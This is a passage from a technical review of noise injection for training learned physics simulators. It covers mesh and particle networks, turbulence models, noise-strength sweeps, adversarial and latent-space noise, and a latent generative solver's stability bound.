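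Even with a correct target, the network can learn to remove only some errors, because its input is the noisy state without the noise listed separately. An input of 2.1 could be a 2.0 with noise added or a noise-free 2.1 from another recording, and the two have different correct targets. When the input doesn't distinguish these cases, the network learns an average of their targets. It can learn to remove errors that are detectable from the input, such as a particle out of line with its neighbours or a velocity that doesn't fit the ones before it.

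### One acceleration cannot repair two errors

In *Learning Mesh-Based Simulation with Graph Networks*, Pfaff, Fortunato and colleagues (2020) extended the particle method to meshes, which are networks of points joined by edges. Their simulator, MeshGraphNets, predicts the motion of flags and elastic plates and the flow of water and air. Cloth is a second-order system, so the network predicts its acceleration, as in the particle simulator. The acceleration changes the velocity, which then changes the position.

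For cloth, the network's input includes the latest position of each point and one velocity. Pfaff and colleagues add noise to the latest position, which changes the velocity by the same amount. In their worked example, a point moves from 1.4 to 2.0 to 3.0. Its velocity is 0.6 and then 1.0, so the true acceleration is 0.4. Noise of 0.1 turns the position into 2.1 and the velocity into 0.7. The possible targets then lead to these results:

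| Target acceleration | Next velocity (true value 1.0) | Next position (true value 3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, uncorrected | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.3, corrects the velocity | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.2, corrects the position | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.29, a mixture | 0.99 | 3.09 |

If the target acceleration is not corrected for the noise δ, the position error doubles in one step. For true acceleration a, a target of a − δ corrects the velocity and a target of a − 2δ corrects the position, so no single target corrects both. Pfaff and colleagues use a weighted average of the two targets, with weight γ on the position target. The resulting target, a − (1 + γ)δ, leaves an error of −γδ in the velocity and (1 − γ)δ in the position.

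They tuned γ, the weight on position correction, and 0.1 worked best for cloth. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues had tried position weights of 0, 10%, 30% and 100% on goop, and found that correcting the position instead of the velocity made the results worse. This may be because velocity errors accumulate. If nothing else intervenes, a leftover position error of 0.1 stays at 0.1, but a leftover velocity error of 0.1 moves the point another 0.1 off course at every step, reaching 1.0 after ten steps. Cloth has a rest shape, so a displaced point stretches the fabric around it, which may be why a little position correction helped there.

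Someone who writes the loss in the most natural way, on the next position, can choose γ = 1 without realising it, and that option did worse on goop. A loss on the next velocity gives γ = 0.

MeshGraphNets mostly doesn't use the random walk because the model takes in so little history. Pfaff and colleagues found that more past states led to overfitting, so they gave the network one past velocity for cloth and none for the other systems. In an experiment with a longer history, they used a random walk scaled so that the noise at the last step had the intended variance.

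### Noise strengths for six mesh systems

Pfaff and colleagues chose the noise strength by trying values around the model's one-step error, two for every factor of ten. The table compares their final choices with the finished models' root-mean-square errors, which are in the same units as the noise.

| System | Noise | One-step error | Noise divided by one-step error | Rollout error (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
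| Flag, fixed mesh | 0.001 (position) | 0.00108 | 0.9 | 0.139 (400) |
| Flag, changing mesh | 0.003 (position) | 0.00157 | 1.9 | 0.151 (250) |
| Cloth touching a sphere | 0.001 (position) | 0.00029 | 3.4 | 0.028 (500) |
| Bending plate | 0.003 (position) | 0.00025 | 12 | 0.015 (400) |
| Water around a cylinder | 0.02 (momentum) | 0.0023 | 8.5 | 0.041 (600) |
| Air around a wing | 10 (momentum) | 0.314 | 32 | 11.5 (600) |

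For the wing, they also added noise of 0.01 to the air's density. The noise strengths range from about 1 to 32 times the one-step error, so this error is only a starting point when searching for the right strength. Absolute values transfer even less well, since the two noise settings for momentum differ by a factor of 500.

A MeshGraphNets model trained on 400-step recordings stayed stable for 40,000 steps, but noise was not enough to make other designs this stable. Pfaff and colleagues also trained their comparison models with noise. The particle simulator still became unstable on the flag because its inputs contain no information about the cloth's rest shape, which noise can't supply, and a simpler graph network produced no stable rollouts for the wing. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues tried versions of continuous convolution, a rival method for particles, with their noise and longer input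 history. The best version still had larger rollout errors than their own model on all six test systems.

### Coarse turbulence: noise helps some systems and harms others

These comparisons concern the design of the network more than the value of noise. In *Learned Coarse Models for Efficient Turbulence Simulation*, Stachenfeld, Fielding and colleagues (2021) trained models with and without noise. Their simulators store velocity, density and pressure on a regular grid much coarser than a conventional solver would need. In the main three-dimensional test, the conventional solver used a 128 × 128 × 128 grid and a time step of 0.0005, while the learned simulator used a 32 × 32 × 32 grid and a time step of 0.032.

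Stachenfeld and colleagues trained a network to predict the change in every grid value. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, in dimensionless units, to the input and subtracted it from the target. This increased the one-step error but made the rollouts more stable, especially for models that take many small steps.

They also varied the time step on its own. Longer steps made each prediction harder, so one-step error kept rising, but rollout error was lowest at a step of around 0.032. With steps below 0.008, the models had to make more than 125 predictions per unit of time, compared with 31 at the best step, and they often became unstable. Adding noise partly stabilised them. A longer time step is therefore a second remedy, and it also makes the simulator faster. It's worth trying first if the application doesn't need the intermediate states, particularly since the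 damping that noise can cause gets worse with shorter steps.

The effect of noise on several kinds of network depended on the physical system:

- On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the chaotic waves in one dimension, noise made the results worse.
- On a two-dimensional incompressible flow, it particularly helped Fourier neural operators, networks that process the field as a sum of waves.
- On three-dimensional compressible turbulence, its main effect was to stabilise the rollouts.

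The first of these results seems to contradict Wikner and colleagues, whose reservoir computers benefited greatly from noise on the same equation. But those networks were deliberately made hard to stabilise, and their best noise was only 0.0002 times the spread of the data. If Stachenfeld and colleagues used their standard noise level of 0.01 on this equation, their noise was about fifty times as strong. The harm they found is therefore good evidence against using a strength that works for one system as the default for all systems. It is only weak evidence against using noise on chaotic waves in general.

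Noise also had a mixed effect on physical constraints. It helped the main model, a convolutional network, keep the average velocity of the waves near its true value, and it helped keep the two-dimensional flow nearly free of divergence, as an incompressible fluid must be. But in three dimensions, total mass, momentum and energy drifted with or without noise. Stachenfeld and colleagues suspect this is because these totals account for only 5 degrees of freedom among 163,840 output values.

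The statistics of the noise support the same conclusion. Independent noise of 0.01 on the 32,768 points of one field nearly cancels in the average, leaving a typical shift of 0.01/√32,768, or about 0.00006. Training inputs therefore almost never have a clearly wrong total mass, and the model has little chance to learn to correct one. The average shifts more on a one-dimensional grid, which has far fewer points. But independent noise disturbs divergence everywhere, because divergence is a local quantity. If this explanation is right, adding some noise that shifts the whole field together should help preserve a total, although Stachenfeld and colleagues did not try this.

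Noise also did not solve the problem of unfamiliar starting conditions. The main model did badly on flows with more compression than it had seen in training, whether or not it was trained with noise. An extra loss term for conserved quantities helped somewhat.

### A heat simulator trained without recordings

*Physics-informed MeshGraphNets (PI-MGNs)* (Würth, Freymuth and colleagues, 2024) also compares results with and without noise. Its simulator predicts how heat spreads through parts of varying shape. It learns without recorded simulations, using a loss that measures how far the predicted temperatures violate the heat equation.

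Würth and colleagues add noise to the temperature differences between neighbouring points that the network receives as input. The equation in the loss still starts from the noise-free temperatures, so the network has to produce the right solution from a noisy input. This has the same effect as correcting the target for the noise, without a subtraction step.

They trained each version five times on small meshes, then tested it on both small and much larger meshes. The table gives the mean error as a percentage of the size of the true solution, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

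| Test | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Small L-shaped parts | 1.72 ± 0.11 | 1.61 ± 1.55 |
| Small parts of mixed material | 0.073 ± 0.015 | 0.086 ± 0.016 |
| Small hollow cylinders | 8.6 ± 0.3 | 8.9 ± 0.7 |
| Corrugated sheet, 10 sections | 4.5 ± 1.3 | 4.9 ± 2.6 |
| Corrugated sheet, 100 sections | 4.1 ± 0.6 | 3.4 ± 0.2 |
| Large grid of mixed material | 0.59 ± 0.11 | 0.69 ± 0.08 |
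| Long hollow cylinder | 13.8 ± 3.4 | 24.1 ± 14.2 |

On the small parts, noise hardly changed the mean error, but in two of the three cases it made results more consistent between training runs, most clearly for the L-shaped parts. On the large parts, it helped in three of the four cases and did some harm in the fourth. The biggest difference was 10 percentage points, on the long cylinder, but with five runs and such a wide spread, that is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

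This was also an easy test for a simulator without noise. The network predicts 20 time steps at once, so a test of 100 time steps requires only five predictions in a row, and errors have little chance to build up. Heat flow also smooths out disturbances by itself. Because there are no recordings, both versions train on inputs that the model predicted earlier, which already contain realistic errors. Würth and colleagues suggest that this may help to stabilise the rollout. The experiment therefore measures what noise adds to a model that already learns from its own predictions, and it found a modest gain in reliability. It provides little evidence about models that are trained on single steps and then run for hundreds, which is the setting where the particle and mesh recipes are used.

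### Later uses of the recipe

Allen and colleagues used noise-trained simulators to design objects, such as a landscape that guides water into two pools. Their method runs a rollout, calculates how changing each feature of the design would affect the result, and uses this to improve the design. This requires passing gradients backwards through as many as 300 predictions. In one test, designs improved as rollouts lengthened to 225 steps, but got worse with longer rollouts.

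They speculate, but do not show experimentally, that noise contributed by making the gradients smoother. This fits the theory, because a gradient through many steps is a product of the Jacobians of those steps, and noise penalises large Jacobians. The same sensitivity that makes errors grow in a rollout can also make gradients explode during backpropagation.

In another design task, they used a network to predict the steady airflow around a wing in a single step, with no rollout. They added noise to the mesh coordinates to prepare the network for unfamiliar wing shapes, setting the noise at each point to 1% of the average length of the surrounding edges. This rule is sensible for uneven meshes. In the wing dataset of Pfaff and colleagues, edges range from 0.0002 to 3.5 metres, so fixed noise of 0.001 metres would scramble the smallest cells and make no difference to the largest.

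*Differentiable Graph Neural Network Simulator for the Back-Analysis of Post-Liquefaction Residual Strength* (Choi and Macedo, 2026) still uses the 2020 particle recipe of random-walk noise and corrected acceleration targets, but with different noise levels. It studies dams that collapsed when wet soil lost its strength and began to flow, and uses the distance the soil travelled to work out how much strength it had left. Choi and Macedo trained one model for large slopes and one for small slopes. They based the noise on the spread of velocities in each training set, which gave 0.067 metres per second for the large slopes and 0.020 for the small ones. The original value of 0.0003 would not have carried over, because it was tied to a container 1 unit wide and a particular time step.

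Both models were trained with noise, so we can't tell from their accuracy how much the noise contributed. For the Lower San Fernando dam, a 700-step rollout took about one minute, compared with about an hour for the conventional simulation. With the same soil strengths, the two methods agreed to within about a metre on how far the soil travelled, out of 53 metres. The estimated strength of the liquefied soil was 18.9 kilopascals, compared with 18.7 in an earlier study.

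## Choosing the strength and schedule of input-space noise

The best noise strength in the mesh simulators ranged from about 1 to 32 times the one-step error, so engineers have to search for the right strength for each system rather than copy it from another. If they search carelessly, they can miss a narrow optimum, mistake random variation for an effect of the noise, or pick a strength that suits a different rollout length from the one they need.

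### A procedure for the search

1. Rescale every variable to zero mean and unit variance over the training data, so that noise of 0.01 means 1% of each variable's spread.
2. Train a model without noise and measure its root-mean-square one-step error on held-out trajectories, in the rescaled units.
3. Train models with noise at 0.3, 1, 3, 10 and 30 times that error, which is the spacing Pfaff and colleagues used. If the best strength lies at either end, extend the range.
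4. For every model, including the noiseless one, choose the training checkpoint by rollout error on held-out trajectories. The rollouts should be as long as those in the intended use.
5. Repeat the two best strengths and the noiseless model with at least three random seeds.
6. Try half and twice the winning strength.
7. Measure the winner's error on trajectories that played no part in the selection.

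Training losses can't be used to compare noise strengths, because the same loss corresponds to a different physical error at each strength. Stachenfeld and colleagues point out that noise on the input also changes the target, and therefore the variance used to normalise it. If the true changes and the noise each have a standard deviation of 0.01, the corrected targets have a standard deviation of 0.014.

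Averages over rollouts can also mislead, because a single diverging rollout can dominate them. In *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates*, Huang and Greenberg (2025) trained eight networks without noise to predict waves in a closed basin. After 300 steps, six had no defined average error because some of their rollouts had diverged to infinity. A seventh had an average error of 1,743, compared with 0.14 for the best. It is safer to compare medians, treating a diverged rollout as having infinite error, and to count divergences separately.

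If there is time to tune only one setting, noise strength is a sensible choice. Stachenfeld and colleagues tried a range of strengths for each of their systems and tuned little else. The harm they found from noise on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation is therefore less likely to be due to a strength chosen for another system. But the lowest strength they tried may still have been well above the 0.0002 that suited the reservoir computers of Wikner and colleagues.

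### A sweep on bending beams

Bazzi, Cardinaux and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Coarsening for Multigrid Graph Neural Surrogates*, trained a graph network to predict how solid objects deform. On DeformingBeam, a dataset of bending elastic beams, they compared four noise strengths:

| Noise | Noise divided by noiseless one-step error | One-step error | Rollout error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00028 | 0.190 |
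| 0.0002 | 0.7 | 0.00033 | 0.286 |
| 0.002 | 7 | 0.00043 | 0.040 |
| 0.02 | 72 | 0.00070 | 0.199 |

The best noise strength, 0.002, cut the rollout error by almost 80% but raised the one-step error by about half, so anyone selecting by one-step error would have chosen no noise. The tested strengths are a factor of ten apart, so a finer sweep might find a lower error, possibly well away from 0.002. Bazzi and colleagues chose the strength using the same validation data that these rollout errors come from, so the error reported for 0.002 is probably slightly too low.

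The table gives no spread over random seeds, but the same paper's results on another dataset, a plate under load, suggest how large it might be. There, MeshGraphNets had a rollout error of 0.0128 with a standard deviation over seeds of 0.0041, or 32% of the mean, while its one-step error varied by only 0.6%. If rollout errors on the beams vary by a similar proportion, the rise from 0.190 to 0.286 with noise of 0.0002 is less than one standard deviation of the difference between two single runs. The fall to 0.040 with noise of 0.002 is about 2.4 standard deviations. So the benefit at 0.002 is probably real, but the harm at 0.0002 could easily be chance.

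### How a little noise could be worse than none

Weak noise can also make single steps less accurate without teaching the network much about correcting errors. If the target leads from the noisy input to the true next state, a network that ignores noise of strength σ makes an extra squared error of about σ². At σ = 0.0002, this is half the squared one-step error of the noiseless model, so learning to remove the noise does little to reduce the loss. At 0.002, it is about 50 times the squared one-step error, and removing the noise becomes the main task. At 0.02, it is more than 5,000 times, and the motion of the beam hardly matters to the loss.

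Weak noise also shrinks unwanted weights slowly. According to Floryan's linear analysis, noise of 0.0002 takes 100 times as long to do this as noise of 0.002.

Finally, weak noise covers too small a region. In the beam experiment, noise of 0.0002 was smaller than the model's one-step error, so even the second input of a rollout would typically lie outside the disturbances seen in training. *Autoregressive Physics-Informed Neural-Operator Surrogates…* (Etienam, Blom and colleagues, 2026) proves that if Gaussian noise of strength σ is added to both a true state and a predicted state at distance e from it, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most e/(2σ). This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For one variable with an error of 0.001 and noise of 0.002, the bound is 0.25, so most noisy training inputs could equally have come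 from the rollout.

The guarantee disappears when there are many variables. If 1,000 variables are each wrong by 0.001, the distance e is 0.032 and the bound is 7.9, which restricts nothing. Even noise of the right size in each variable can differ from rollout errors in its pattern across variables.

### Noise does not always cost one-step accuracy

In the beam sweep, the one-step error rose with every increase in noise. But noise also makes a model less likely to fit chance patterns in its training data, and if there are enough of these patterns, predictions from new states improve. An (1996) found such improvements in ordinary regression and classification.

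A linear example shows when to expect a one-step improvement. Suppose the true weight is a, there are m training pairs, and each recorded next state includes an independent random part of standard deviation τ that the model's input can't explain, perhaps because some variables went unrecorded. Without noise, the fitted weight scatters around a. Noise shrinks the weight, which reduces the scatter but adds a bias. The expected one-step error on new data is smallest at

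σ = τ / (|a|·√m)

With a = 1 and τ = 0.1, the best noise for single steps is 0.01 for 100 pairs and 0.0001 for a million. Adding noise will therefore probably reduce one-step accuracy when there are plenty of recordings from a deterministic solver, but may improve it when data are scarce or the inputs incomplete. The formula does not give the best noise for rollouts, which also has to limit the growth of errors.

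### The best strength depends on the length of the rollout

Huang and Greenberg also trained their wave models with noise of 0.0001. The models predict the height of the water on a 100 × 100 grid in five-minute steps, and a formula from the conventional solver then gives the velocities. Noise lowered the error of very long rollouts but made shorter ones less accurate. This was clearest for the network that respected the symmetries of the basin and conserved mass, which was more accurate when trained without noise for the first 25 hours (300 steps), but had lower error later in the rollout when trained with it.

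The error recursion can produce this kind of crossing. Suppose a noiseless model has fresh error ε = 0.01 and amplification L = 1.05, and training with noise doubles ε to 0.02 but lowers L to 1. The noiseless model has the smaller error bound for the first 26 steps, and the noise-trained model has the smaller one after that. By step 100, the bound is about 26 for the noiseless model and 2 for the noise-trained model. Testing over 20 steps would therefore lead to a different choice of model than testing over 100 steps, and each choice would be right for rollouts of that length.

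On a second system, decaying two-dimensional turbulence, Huang and Greenberg used noise of 0.001 and found no clear gain in accuracy. Unconstrained networks became slightly more accurate in long rollouts, while the fully constrained network lost accuracy but remained very stable. They tested only one strength per system, so the lack of a clear gain could be due to either a weakness of noise injection or a poor choice of strength. They also used single-step validation loss to decide when to stop training and which checkpoints to keep, which may have put the noise-trained models at a disadvantage in long rollouts.

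### An optimum in reservoir computers

The most thorough sweep of noise strength used small models. Zhai, Kong and Lai (2022), in *Emergence of a stochastic resonance in machine learning*, trained reservoir computers on two chaotic systems: the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and the Mackey–Glass equation, in which the rate of change depends on the state some time earlier. They varied the noise from 10⁻⁸ to about 0.3 on a logarithmic scale. At each strength they retuned the other five settings, including the penalty on large weights, and evaluated 80 reservoirs.

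Retuning the other hyperparameters at each noise strength makes the comparison fair. Noise and a weight penalty have overlapping effects, so a penalty tuned without noise will probably be too strong once noise is added. Keeping the penalty fixed during a sweep can therefore make noise look worse than it is. In a deep network, retuning everything at every strength usually takes too much compute, but one can at least retune the weight decay and training time at the best strength.

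Performance peaked at an intermediate noise strength in each system. Zhai and colleagues call this a stochastic resonance, after the physical effect in which moderate noise improves a system's response to a weak signal. The intermediate strength gave the lowest short-term error, the longest accurate forecasts and the largest share of reservoirs whose error stayed below a threshold. It also gave the most faithful long-term behaviour, over 100 Lyapunov times for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. So the conflict between short and long rollouts seen in the shallow-water models isn't inevitable.

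The optimal strengths were:

| System | Best noise |
|---|---|
| Mackey–Glass, delay 17 | 0.0004 |
| Mackey–Glass, delay 30 | 0.011 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 0.0045 |

The two Mackey–Glass systems differ only in the delay, yet their optima differ by a factor of 28. Part of the gap may come from other settings that also changed. For example, the optimised reservoir was almost fully connected for the shorter delay and sparse for the longer one.

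Zhai and colleagues argue that the best noise should be of the same order as the one-step error of the noiseless model, and their examples agree. But the best noise was seven times that error in the beam sweep and up to 32 times in the mesh simulators, so the rule can set the noise too low for deep networks. It is still a good centre for a search over noise strengths.

A well-chosen noise strength can make a simple model competitive with a more elaborate one. *Benchmarking Autoregressive Conditional Diffusion Models for Turbulent Flow Simulation* (2023) compares a U-Net, a standard convolutional network, with a diffusion model, which generates each new state by gradually removing noise from a random field. With training noise, the U-Net matched or slightly exceeded the diffusion model's accuracy, and its stability was competitive. The diffusion model normally adds noise to the past states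 it predicts from. Without that noise, the diffusion model tolerated errors less well, but ordinary training noise of a suitable strength restored most of the tolerance. Even with training noise, the U-Net could not produce a range of possible outcomes as the diffusion model can.

### Switching the noise off before the end

Noise strength can also change during training. Wei, Qadeer and Stinis (2026), in *Mamba-Assisted Non-Markovian Closure for Reduced-Order Modeling*, train networks to supply the influence of variables that a simplified simulation does not resolve. They use no noise for the first 10% of training, noise of 0.0005 on the rescaled inputs until 80%, and none for the last 20%. This schedule is meant to teach the networks the basic behaviour first, then robustness, and then fine accuracy.

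Linear theory supports the last phase, which would remove the bias caused by noise while keeping the stability. Once the noise stops, gradient descent corrects the weights that noise has made too small in directions with data, but it does not restore those that noise has removed in directions without data. In the single-weight example with noise of 0.1, the fitted weight would return from 0.990 to 1. A weight that noise had reduced to zero in a direction without data would stay at zero.

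A deep network has no such guarantee, because the same weights affect both kinds of direction and refitting one can disturb the other. In Wei and colleagues' training runs, the learning rate has already fallen to about an eighth of its peak when the noise stops, which limits how much the network can change. They describe the schedule without comparing it with constant noise. Anyone who adopts it can check for disturbance with little extra compute by saving the model when the noise stops and comparing its rollout error with that of the final model.

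### Scaling the noise to the local value

Noise with a constant standard deviation can be large relative to small values and negligible relative to large ones. Etienam and colleagues vary the noise with the size of the value in an oil reservoir simulator, which predicts pressure and saturation (the share of the pore space that each fluid fills). During training, the model takes its own predictions as input. In half of the batches, they add noise to this fed-back state x, with a standard deviation equal to the larger of 0.02 and 0.05·|x|.

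In practice, this rule adds nearly constant noise. The 0.001 never applies, because 0.02 is always larger, and the proportional part applies only when |x| exceeds 0.4. The simulator limits its rescaled states to between 0 and 1, so the noise varies only from 0.02 to 0.05.

Making the noise depend more strongly on the local value could keep quantities such as saturation positive. With a floor of 0.02, the noise often makes a saturation of 0.01 negative, which is impossible in a real reservoir. But proportional noise also depends on where the scale has its zero, so the same temperature would receive very different noise in degrees Celsius and in kelvins. Etienam and colleagues explain the rule by the need to cover states that a rollout may reach, but don't test it against plain Gaussian noise. For variables without a natural zero, constant noise on rescaled values is simpler.

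### Noise with a spatial pattern

A learned simulator may put a whole vortex slightly in the wrong place, an error that independent noise at each grid point almost never produces. An engineer could imitate such errors by smoothing random noise over neighbouring points and rescaling it to the desired strength. The errors of a model trained without noise would show which patterns to imitate.

However, a clean target is less likely to be correct when the noise is smooth. *Staying on the Attractor* (2026), which concerns three-dimensional turbulence, explains that a clean target normally works because the flow removes most of a small-scale disturbance within one step, so the undisturbed future is nearly the right answer. But a displaced vortex doesn't return to its old position by itself, so training on a clean target would teach the model to erase a difference that the real flow would preserve.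 Running the conventional solver from the disturbed state would give the correct target but would take more computation.

There seems to be no published test comparing spatially correlated noise with independent noise in a learned simulator. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues compared noise patterns that differed in their correlation over time, and their results favoured the random walk.

### Worst-case noise

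An alternative to random noise is adversarial noise, which shifts the input in the direction that most increases the model's error. Finding that direction requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which takes at least one extra pass through the network.

Training with random noise can barely penalise error growth in a single direction. Suppose a model has 4,096 variables and, at each step, doubles errors in one direction and halves them in all the others. Removing the growing direction would lower the average penalty from random noise by less than 0.4%, yet an error in that direction grows about a thousandfold in ten steps. Adversarial noise concentrates on that direction, so it acts more directly on L, which is a worst-case measure. In a chaotic system, however, the most sensitive direction may be one in which true states also separate, and a clean target is then most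 wrong in the direction where adversarial noise is concentrated.

Unlike schedules, local scaling and spatial patterns, adversarial noise has been tested directly against Gaussian noise. In 2022, *Adversarial Noise Injection for Learned Turbulence Simulations* reported that adversarial noise helped to stabilise rollouts, keep the loss lower and preserve energy in certain classes of two-dimensional turbulence. In turbulence with continuous driving, no kind of noise improved rollouts significantly, although adversarial noise helped somewhat. These results are modest support for a method that adds computation to each training step. Adversarial noise is worth trying after a proper sweep of Gaussian strengths has failed, particularly if the rollouts diverge in the same pattern each time.

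## Adding noise to the latent state of a physics model

In a simulator that stays in latent space, noise on the latent state can cover errors that noise on the measured variables misses. But its strength is harder to judge than that of, say, 0.1 bar of noise on a pressure, because the effect of 0.1 of noise on a latent value depends on what the encoder has learned.

### The procedure

1. Train an encoder and a decoder to reconstruct individual states of the system, without any prediction over time.
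2. Freeze both, encode all the training trajectories and save the latent states.
3. Rescale every latent component to zero mean and unit variance over the training data. A penalty in step 1 that pulls the latent states towards a standard Gaussian distribution can do part of this work.
4. For every training pair, add noise to the current latent state. If the network also receives earlier latent states, consider adding noise to those as well, since predictions soon fill the whole history in a rollout.
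5. Keep the next latent state clean as the target. If the network predicts a change or a rate, subtract the noise from the target, as for input-space noise.
6. Choose the noise strength and the checkpoint by rollout error, measured after decoding.
7. In use, encode the starting state, run the predicting network repeatedly without noise, and decode whichever states are of interest.

*Learning Aerosol Coagulation Dynamics in Latent Space with a Scale-Covariant Neural ODE* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this procedure to airborne particles that collide and merge. A frozen encoder turns a population of about 1,000 simulated particles into nine latent numbers, and the total particle count is the tenth. A small network predicts how fast these ten numbers change. Each training rollout covers 1 to 12 hours, starting from a perturbed latent state and continuing from the model's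 own predictions.

The perturbation has a standard deviation of 0.1, in units of the typical change per hour. Tang and colleagues subtract the perturbation from the first target rate, so a network that matched that target would cancel it in one step. But their loss on the rates compares averages over the whole rollout, so in a 12-hour rollout the network can also satisfy this loss by removing the perturbation later.

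Scaling the noise to the change per step, rather than to the spread of the latent state, may avoid the extra damping that shorter time steps otherwise cause. If the noise shrinks in proportion to the step, the linear formula implies that halving the step halves the damping.

Over 48 hours and 2,000 test trajectories, the median error was 3.5% for the nine latent numbers and 0.52% for the total number of particles. These errors are the difference between the prediction and the truth divided by the sum of their magnitudes, so they are about half the usual relative error. The procedure can therefore be part of an accurate simulator, but Tang and colleagues point out that their experiments do not isolate the effect of the noise.

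### How joint training can defeat the noise

An encoder that is still training can weaken the noise by enlarging the latent state, and a small example shows how much this lowers the loss. Take a single latent value with spread c that keeps its value from one step to the next, so the true weight is 1. With noise of strength σ on the input and a clean target, the best weight is c²/(c² + σ²), as in the earlier linear example, and the remaining squared error is c²σ²/(c² + σ²). For σ = 0.1:

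| Latent spread, c | Fitted weight | Squared error in latent units | Squared error divided by c² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |

A loss on the decoded prediction depends on the size of the noise relative to the spread of the latent state, because the decoder can undo any change of scale. If fixed-size noise starts at 10% of the spread, the encoder can reduce it to 1% by making its output ten times larger, which can cut the loss a hundredfold. The training curve looks excellent, but the network may be no more stable than one trained with hardly any noise. An engineer can detect this by plotting the spread of the latent state during training.

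A loss that compares latent states directly depends on the third column instead, and is smallest when the latent state shrinks to nothing. This opposite failure is known as collapse. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) explains that if predicting the next latent state is the only objective, the encoder can map every image to the same constant, which makes prediction trivial. The third column also shows that the noise only weakly constrains the scale. Increasing the spread from 1 to 10 raises the error by only 1%, so a slight advantage elsewhere in the loss could drive the scale up. A real network's own prediction errors also grow with the latent state, which pushes the scale down.

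The clearest evidence of these opposing forces comes from text generation. In *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model*, Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder, a decoder and a denoising network together. They found that the reconstruction loss encourages large latent states, which are easier to decode, while the denoising loss encourages small ones, which are easier to denoise. When both losses acted on the encoder from the start, the denoising loss dominated and the latent states shrank quickly. The generated text then scored 0.4 on Mauve, a measure of similarity to real text on which real text scores 100. The score was 67.0 when the denoising loss reached the encoder gradually, over the first 50,000 training steps.

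### Fixing the scale

Freezing the encoder removes the problem, because training the predicting network then can't change the latent state. It also saves computation, because each state needs encoding only once. But the encoder has learned to reconstruct states, and may arrange them in a way that makes their evolution hard to predict. Meshchaninov and colleagues measured this effect for text. With the same decoder noise, a frozen encoder gave a Mauve score of 34.0, compared with 89.1 for joint training. The gap may be a different size for fluid flow, which differs greatly from text, but it's a reason not to assume that freezing is harmless.

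Normalisation is the simplest safeguard when the encoder is still training. A layer that rescales every latent component to unit variance makes noise of 0.1 equal to 10% of each component's spread, however the encoder scales its output. The encoder can still weaken the noise by copying the same quantity into many components, because the network can then average the copies. If the noise on each copy is independent, averaging 100 copies cuts it to a tenth. Rescaling each latent vector to a fixed length is a weaker safeguard, because the encoder can put most of that length into a few components.

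The third guard is a penalty that pulls the latent states towards a standard Gaussian distribution, which has unit variance in every direction and no correlation between components. If the latent states matched it exactly, neither enlargement nor copying would be possible. Maes and colleagues use such a penalty in LeWorldModel, which predicts the latent states of camera images for robot control and has no decoder. They project the latent states onto 1,024 random directions, measure how far each projection departs from a standard Gaussian, and add the average departure to the loss. With this penalty, they trained the encoder and predicting network together without collapse. They add no noise to the latent state, so their result is evidence only that the penalty prevents shrinking. Theory suggests that it would also stop an encoder from escaping noise, but their experiments don't test this.

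A variational autoencoder (VAE) has a penalty of this kind built in. Its encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each latent value, and its decoder receives a random sample from that distribution. The loss includes the penalty ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²), multiplied by a chosen weight. Increasing μ from 1 to 10 raises the ½μ² term from 0.5 to 50. With a weight of 0.001, the term's contribution to the loss rises from 0.0005 to 0.05, which may or may not matter next to the reconstruction loss. A weak penalty therefore doesn't guarantee unit variance, so it is worth measuring the spread of the latent values before choosing a noise strength.

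### The Latent Generative Solver

*Latent Generative Solvers for Generalizable Long-Term Physics Simulation* (Chen and Deng, 2026) presents the Latent Generative Solver (LGS), which covers 16 two-dimensional systems, including several kinds of fluid flow, shallow water and reacting chemicals. A VAE with a weak Gaussian penalty (weight 0.001) compresses each state from 49,152 values to 4,096. Chen and Deng freeze the VAE and train a second network to predict the next latent state. They also measure the effect of adding noise to the latent state.

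In this model, x is the current latent state, y is the next one and z is standard Gaussian noise. One training example works as follows:

1. Draw a noise level k at random between 0 and a chosen maximum, by default 1.
2. Replace the current latent state with the mixture (1 − k)x + kz.
3. Draw a number t between 0 and 1, and go that fraction of the way from the mixture to y.
4. Give the network this intermediate point, the value of t and a context computed from a history of four frames. It has to predict y.
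5. Divide the prediction error by 1 − t, or by 0.05 if that is larger, and square it.

Suppose one latent value is 1.0 now and 1.2 at the next step. With k = 0.2 and z = −0.5, the mixture is 0.7. With t = 0.5, the network receives 0.95 and should still output 1.2. The division in step 5 makes errors near the end of the path count up to 400 times as much as errors at the start.

Steps 3 to 5 are a form of flow matching, which trains a network to move a starting point gradually to a target. During a rollout, LGS starts from its latest latent state without adding noise. It moves towards the predicted next state in 20 small steps, making a new prediction at each one. The network never receives k, so it must estimate the noise level from the input.

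This noise is far stronger than any in the earlier sections. If the latent values have unit spread, half of the training examples contain more noise than signal, while the best noise level for the reservoir computers was between 0.0002 and about 0.01 of the data's spread. At k = 1 the mixture contains no information about the current state, and the network must rely on the context. The mixture also multiplies the signal by 1 − k, whereas ordinary added noise leaves it unscaled.

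### The stability theorem and its assumption

Chen and Deng prove that the error of LGS stays bounded under certain conditions. They compare the trained model with an ideal version of the same flow. Suppose that one step of the ideal version brings any two latent states closer together, multiplying their distance by at most ρ, with ρ below 1. Suppose also that, from any state in the rollout, the trained model lands at most B away from the ideal one. The distance between the two rollouts after n steps is then at most

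ρⁿ·δ(0) + B·(1 − ρⁿ)/(1 − ρ)

where δ(0) is the initial distance. For ρ = 0.9 and B = 0.01, it levels off at 0.1 or less.

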